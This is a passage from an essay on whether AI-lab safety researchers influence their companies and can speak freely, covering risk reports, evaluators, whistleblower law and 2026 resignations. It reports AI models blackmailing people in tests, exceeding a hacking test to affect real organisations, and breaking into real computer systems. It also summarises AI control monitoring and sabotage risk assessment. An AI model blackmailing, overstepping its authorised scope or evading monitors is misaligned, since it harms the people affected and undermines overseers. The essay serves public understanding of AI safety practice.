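Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, and it reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. The early perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations and don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable.

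Later models still misbehaved. In the summer of 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges.

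In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

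Today's low risk doesn't prove that a lab's safety team has succeeded. Kutasov and colleagues did make deployed models behave better, which is more than one would expect from reading Remmelt and Rogero. Whether they also made a catastrophe less likely depends on how their methods work on models strong enough to cause one. Meanwhile, a fall in the blackmail rate from 96% to zero is very good publicity, so the work could make Anthropic look much safer before anyone knows how much the risk has fallen.

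### Could researchers do the same work outside?

Geoffrey Irving, who helped start DeepMind's first large language model, left the company to become a research director at AISI and later its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote in 2026 as he prepared to leave, he recalled believing that most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside an AI company, and called this "a bad take". He still thinks some work goes most smoothly in a lab, such as training at full scale or examining the inner workings of the strongest models. But he argues that people at labs easily come to see this as the only work that matters, and that groupthink helps confine them to a narrow range of approaches. Irving has an interest in this argument because he is starting a nonprofit to do alignment research, but he has worked both inside and outside a lab.

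The blackmail research only partly needed a lab. A commenter on Hacker News, discussing *Teaching Claude Why*, noted that Anthropic had run very similar experiments on small models that anyone can download. An outside group could probably have discovered that models learn better from reasons than from examples, though only Anthropic could build that discovery into Claude.

Labs do adopt outside ideas. When Wiblin asked which external research had helped DeepMind most, Shah picked the work on "AI control" by Redwood Research, a nonprofit. Control means preventing a model from doing serious harm even if it tries to, for example by having a weaker but more trusted model check its work. Outsiders worked out much of the theory, but lab staff had to implement it. According to Irving, no developer had such defences when AISI began studying them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed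 monitors of this kind.

Outsiders also find things that insiders miss. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, in transcripts the search had overlooked.

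The labs' advantage in access has also narrowed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team the kind of access its own employees have. It is making a similar arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies each expect to spend at least $1 billion on such evaluation over five years. But Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are still no agreed standards for what evaluators may see and no settled way to pay for their work. For now, a lab can largely decide how much to show them.

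Working outside a lab doesn't entirely avoid the reputational problem. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that doing lab-style safety research elsewhere has many of the same drawbacks, including safety-washing. When METR agrees that a lab's risk is low, it probably reassures people more than an employee could. The invented figures for the imaginary lab included no reputational harm from the outside job, which is too generous for an evaluator. But an evaluator can also contradict the lab in public. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research, and expected the company to revise the public version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's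 own early warning threshold.

### How employees influence a large company

Nanda argues that many useful safety measures at large companies have no opponents, but won't happen, or will happen much later, unless a safety team does the work. He used to think of large companies as efficient markets, where someone would already be working on any safety measure that would make money and no one would allow one that wouldn't, but he told Wiblin that he now finds this "incredibly wrong". Nobody at a big company has the job of looking across the whole organisation for things to fix, and people in machine learning tend to deal with current faults and distrust predictions about future ones.

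A few senior people who know how the company works make the case for safety techniques to everyone else. The rest of the team supports them by showing that a technique works, cutting its cost or building it, since a busy manager finds it easier to accept code that is already written. In his exchange with Soares on LessWrong, Nanda added that different groups control training methods, security, lobbying and the press office. An employee who fails to persuade one group may still persuade another.

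Shah puts more emphasis on DeepMind's limits. A model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it supports, and a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make it worse at any of the others. DeepMind can make only a few safety changes at a time. He advises people who want something from an AI company to think of it as apathetic rather than hostile, and to show it exactly what to do and why this won't harm anything else. His own team now has plenty of ideas but too few people to implement them, so a good engineer might contribute more than another researcher with a new theory.

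Derek Shiller, who had defended even ceremonial safety roles against Remmelt, suggested that people in them could do more than influence capabilities researchers or blow the whistle. They could keep track of what the lab was doing and use the knowledge later in their careers. They could also leave a written record of internal concerns, and they would already be in place if the company's politics changed. Remmelt answered that competitive pressure had already moved the politics away from safety.

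Rogero is sceptical about whistleblowing as well. He expects labs to restrict the most important information to senior staff, and points out that a person can usually blow the whistle only once and that there may never be one moment when the danger becomes obvious to everyone. To steer the company, a newcomer would have to reach a powerful position without absorbing the lab's outlook, then push against its financial interests and survive the backlash. He thinks the safety-minded people who helped found the labs have already tried this, "and the incentives won".

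Rogero and Nanda mostly discuss different kinds of influence. Rogero wants insiders to slow the lab down, which would cost it money and perhaps put it behind its competitors. Nanda wants the lab to adopt better techniques, many of which it has no reason to resist. An employee could spend years successfully improving the lab's techniques without slowing it down at all.

### Have safety staff changed what labs do?

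The clearest successes are of Nanda's kind. Kutasov and colleagues changed how Anthropic trains its models, and Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) changed what it publishes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assesses the danger that the company's models might act against people's wishes and contribute to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote it as practice for obligations the company might later face under its own policy, and released it with an internal review and one by METR.

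Anthropic has since published more risk reports, not all of them flattering. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In the same report it disclosed that filters meant to stop its models helping anyone make a biological weapon had been off for some users for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treated this as the more serious news. Safety staff had helped establish the reporting practice that exposed the lapse, but nobody had prevented it.

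There is less evidence that safety staff can stop a release. Shah said that before any launch, DeepMind tests its models for present-day harms, such as inciting violence or helping to write a suicide note, and won't launch a model if the results are bad enough. He gave no example of a model that DeepMind had held back.

Some decisions went the other way. Anthropic's original safety policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards, and in 2026 it weakened that commitment. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests. Anthropic's safety staff either failed to prevent the change or agreed with it. They may well have agreed, because some safety researchers dislike firm commitments. Shah had argued a few months earlier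 that such commitments tie a company to ideas that may turn out to be wrong. For example, researchers once wanted to put more writing about alignment into models' training data, and many now want to take it out, partly so that a misaligned model won't know the precautions against it. This is a good argument against committing to particular techniques in advance, but a weaker one against promising to stop if the techniques don't work.

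OpenAI's record is worse. After its superalignment team ended in 2024, the company set up a smaller group to keep AGI development true to its founding mission of benefiting humanity. By February 2026 it had dissolved that group too, and the group's leader had become "chief futurist", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. OpenAI had also fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. The company accused Beiermeister of sexual discrimination, which Beiermeister denied, so it's unclear whether the firing was related to safety. But OpenAI dissolved two safety teams in two years, which suggests that such teams last there only as long as the leadership wants them.

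Staff can have power when enough of them want the same thing. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days, largely because most employees threatened to leave. Many safety researchers later lost confidence in the restored leadership.

Anthropic's safety staff seem to have more influence than OpenAI's. Even so, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but inadequate.

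### Why failures are easier to see

Outsiders are more likely to hear about safety researchers' failures inside a lab than about their successes. Researchers resign and publish letters, and reporters notice when a safety team is disbanded. A success may be a launch postponed for a month or a few lines of code that nobody outside the lab sees. The employee who persuaded the lab to make the change still works there and may not be free to describe it.

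Suppose outsiders hear of half the arguments that safety staff lose and one in twenty of those they win. If outsiders know of ten defeats and one victory, the best guess is that there were about twenty of each. Nobody knows the real rates, but this made-up example shows why a list of well-known defeats can't establish how often safety staff get their way.

The same reasoning can excuse too much, because an employee who believes their influence is large but invisible can keep believing it whatever happens. A lab also has its own reasons to advertise the times it listened to safety staff. Postponed launches and quiet fixes are mostly small victories. If safety staff had permanently stopped a major model, competitors and customers would probably have noticed.

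Evaluators with an employee's access could provide better evidence. Anthropic expects them to track its decisions about building and releasing models, and to speak directly to its staff. They could record what the safety team asked for and what the company did, including in cases the press never reported.

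## Can safety researchers speak freely while they work at a lab?

A safety researcher who publicly calls the AI race reckless does less to shield a lab from criticism than one who stays silent. Outsiders who know only that a respected person has joined the lab will tend to assume that this person finds its conduct acceptable, and the researcher is best placed to correct them. If safety staff could speak freely, they might keep their access and influence without doing much for the lab's reputation.

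### The proposal to speak out

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (September 2025), Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau argued that worried lab employees have a duty to state their views publicly, in terms outsiders can follow. They were addressing employees who think the race is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment and who would prefer a ban on AGI. By their standard, you haven't spoken out if your own colleagues can't tell whether you would prefer a ban.

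An employee could keep the job, and even help the lab compete, while asking for all labs to stop. The United States took a similar approach to nuclear weapons. Bagiński and Buteau point out that it didn't cut its arsenal alone, but stayed ready to build more warheads while people there made clear that they wanted a deal binding both sides.

Their main reason is that nobody can coordinate a halt unless each person knows that the others want one. They also think silence makes it easier for employees to drift into the company's views, and for people who really joined for the pay or the status to hide their motives. Speaking out takes personal sacrifice, so it is some evidence of sincerity. They want staff with influence to press their labs to promise not to retaliate, and to tell the public if they can't get that promise. They think everyone else in the community should praise those who join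 a lab and speak out, and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and stay silent.

That last request annoyed people. One commenter called it an attempted threat, and another predicted that peer pressure would soon push researchers to make statements more extreme than their real views. The second worry is serious, because policymakers can learn little from statements made under peer pressure.

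Staff who answered in the comments held a wide range of views. An OpenAI researcher thought that racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before anyone knows how to stop it killing everyone "seems really bad", and wished the labs could coordinate to avoid it. The Anthropic capabilities employee who called the world's approach reckless went further and was about 70% confident that stopping capability progress worldwide for a few decades would be a substantial improvement. This person often said such things inside Anthropic with little social penalty, but didn't expect the same at other labs.

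Another OpenAI employee felt good about speeding up AI and opposed any pause. They considered dangerous superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought it very unlikely to kill or disempower people in the next few decades. They thought a pause would deprive people of AI's benefits while computing power built up for use once the pause ended. They would still happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. Someone who had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause now thought it premature, because a later pause could draw on better evidence of misalignment and on AI systems able to help with the research.

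Nanda declined the post's request to call publicly for a ban. He doesn't think a ban is politically achievable and would rather campaign for something more likely to happen. He also expected that a public call would either go unnoticed or annoy people at DeepMind and reduce his influence there.

Only people willing to comment on LessWrong took part, so the thread can't show what most lab employees think. But it is a reason not to treat silence as bad faith, since a silent researcher may disagree with a ban.

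### What may a lab restrict?

Nanda and Soares also argued about interviews and podcasts. As Nanda understands it, a large company lets employees talk to the media if it trusts them not to cause damaging headlines, though its press office often insists on the right to edit podcasts. Employees can get away with saying more if they use jargon, such as "self exfiltration" instead of "a model escaping the data centre". Anyone who causes trouble stops getting permission, and giving interviews without permission is a much bigger offence than posting something provocative online.

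Nanda considers this normal in any industry, and thinks audiences should assume that someone representing a large company isn't fully speaking their mind. He tries to say only true things and avoids subjects where the rules would leave him nothing worthwhile to say. But he conceded that people who took his interview with Wiblin as his complete opinion might draw false conclusions, which he called a real downside, but one he thought worth accepting. His concession supports the safety-washing objection, since a lab can gain legitimacy from a researcher who never says anything false if listeners mistake a partial account for a full one.

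Some employees also consult the communications staff about personal writing. Before Carlsmith published his post explaining his move to Anthropic, he showed it to them, although he was speaking only for himself.

Soares was asking researchers only to mention in a friendly aside that the whole situation is crazy and that stopping would be better, then return to the technical discussion. He had in mind something like the Roman senator Cato, who supposedly ended speeches on any subject by calling for the destruction of Carthage. Nanda thought a company would probably respond by withdrawing permission to do media work, perhaps after a warning. He could imagine it firing someone who repeatedly went on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to say inflammatory things, and he thought a company could reasonably object to such behavior.

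Soares thought that losing permission to speak over a casual aside would be reason enough for a researcher to consider leaving. He accepted that a company may stop staff from airing unrelated political opinions, but thought this case was different because many of the field's most eminent scientists share the worry and the labs use alignment research to justify carrying on. He suggested that a researcher who received a warning should first contest it, since it might be only bureaucratic habit, and find out what senior managers would defend. If staying required never saying that the world should stop, he thought it much better to resign and say publicly why. He expected the researcher could do similarly good work elsewhere, possibly at Anthropic, where someone could apparently say these things and stay.

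Nanda answered that a strict press office reveals little about whether a company's engineers will adopt a safer technique. He worried less about safety researchers being fired than about senior managers seeing them as "radical troublemakers" and listening to them less, which he was sure had already happened to some extent. He would therefore rather see people circulate internal memos or post frank comments in company-wide chat channels. Soares agreed that for a little-known researcher, changing opinion inside the lab is probably even better than speaking publicly. They therefore disagree mostly about well-known researchers, whose presence also improves a lab's image the most.

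Internal warnings have also failed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' concerns about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule.

A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind had once agreed with Nanda but now sided with Soares. They remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about talking publicly, even when they didn't much care whether they stayed at OpenAI. In hindsight, there was often nothing definite to fear. If that is common, employees may be able to speak more freely than they think.

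### Contracts, shares and the law

OpenAI staff once had a definite reason to fear speaking out. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity (shares he had already earned) by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. After press coverage, OpenAI backed down and told current and former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whatever they had or hadn't signed. But when pressed to give up other ways of penalising critics, such as excluding them from the private sales where staff can sell their shares, it only repeated its promise about cancellation.

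Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements were milder. A co-founder said the company had never tied them to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. The company began removing them in 2024 because they conflicted with its mission. It told people who had signed them that they could disclose this, and promised not to enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns. This removes most of the legal threat for safety critics, though they have to trust the company to keep its promise.

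Neither change affects unvested equity, which is shares that employees receive only if they stay longer. A researcher who resigns in protest normally gives these up. They could be worth a great deal at Anthropic, which, according to Nolan, was preparing in September 2026 to go public at a value approaching $2 trillion. An employee who wants the shares has a reason to stay, and perhaps to avoid annoying the people who decide whether they can stay.

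The law gives researchers limited protection. Most American whistleblower laws that cover private companies protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, so they may not cover warnings about a dangerous AI model, which may be legal to build. California's SB 53 does protect some warnings about AI, but Sayidali and colleagues note that the danger has to be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify.

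The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public or to national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither by late August.

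Even Grassley's bill might not help someone who followed Bagiński and Buteau's advice. An employee who says on a podcast that the whole AI race is insane is mostly giving an opinion, whereas one who tells regulators that a particular model can escape its test environment is reporting a specific danger. The employee on the podcast would have to rely on their employer's tolerance.

### Sharma, Coxon and the colleagues who agreed

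Three events in 2026 tested that tolerance. In February, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team and warned in a post that "the world is in peril". The post drew about a million views in two days (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*) but had little visible political effect.

In July at least 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development. The signatories included co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist. In 2025 Nanda had said he would be pretty shocked if more than 50 lab employees publicly asked for everyone to be shut down, including themselves. The signatories asked for much less than that, so the letter doesn't prove him wrong. Signing also took less courage than protesting alone would have, because some of the signatories' bosses had signed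 too.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September was the one that got lawmakers' attention. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he was a capabilities researcher. He wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's had but were stuck in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He also said that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear in private, which fits Nanda's description of media rules. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

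Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Axios' *Scoop* quotes him as saying he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which makes him more believable as a critic of the company, though he still held shares in OpenAI. But he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and feared it would cut corners later. Remmelt had said he would keep some hope for safety staff at the labs if employees really blew the whistle. Coxon is only a partial example, since he wasn't on a safety team and exposed no particular misconduct.

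People who kept their jobs then backed Coxon up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, posted in a personal capacity that the more senior employees are, the more worried they tend to be. According to The Code's copy of his thread, he also said that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that he works at Anthropic in the hope of making extinction less likely. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

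There is no public report that Anthropic punished any of them. Benton has since left to work on holding AI companies accountable. Hubinger and Marks may have lost influence with managers in the way Nanda feared, but outsiders probably wouldn't hear about it.

### What followed in politics

Within two days Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and promising outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match the commitment. The next day Amodei told CBS News that the industry had lied about AI's risks "for too long". Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it wouldn't release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

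Binding rules made less progress. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. President Trump, who had called the warnings a "hoax", signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the main AI companies on 29 September. New York's city council considered giving whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay. Its speaker invited Coxon to testify on 5 October.

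Nobody can say how much of this happened because of Coxon. In the same month, the labs disclosed more cases of their models breaking into or probing outside systems, including government websites. Sanders had already been working on restrictions. Lichtenberg adds that public opinion had turned against data centres since the spring, and that a post can spread mostly because it is already spreading, whether or not it is true.

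The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) attributes Coxon's reach to his colleagues. It argues that the labs met earlier protests with silence, but this time an employee in charge of alignment publicly agreed and gave a number. The timing makes this hard to separate from the other explanations, but it is plausible that the replies made Coxon harder to dismiss. If so, Hubinger and Marks achieved something by speaking as employees that they couldn't have achieved by resigning quietly.

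### Can a lab benefit from its critics?

On a hopeful reading, these events show that safety staff can say alarming things, keep their jobs and help change policy. That reading fits Anthropic best. Hubinger and Marks are both senior, and Anthropic has long talked about catastrophic risk, so a junior researcher at another company can't safely assume the same treatment.

On a more cynical reading, candour that harms nobody gives people another reason to trust the lab. After Coxon resigned, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had always been transparent about AI's risks and had been the first lab to publish a framework for reducing catastrophic ones, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Anthropic planned to send the head of the team that tests its models for dangers to the New York hearing, while OpenAI, Google and Meta chose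 policy staff, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The team head may have been the best-informed witness available, but he was also there to represent the company.

The computer scientist Cal Newport was more shocked by the frank statements Hubinger and Marks wrote than by the resignation itself. Reactions like his suggest that such statements don't simply make a lab look good.

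An employee who only warns of extinction can still leave listeners thinking that the right people are in charge. Soares wants researchers to add that the world should stop all the labs, including their own, a message that is much harder for a company to use as advertising. Hubinger's post fell somewhere between the two, since he admitted that Anthropic had no adequate plan but also vouched for its efforts. A tougher test of a lab's tolerance would be whether a safety researcher could publicly ask the government to block the company's next model and keep their job.
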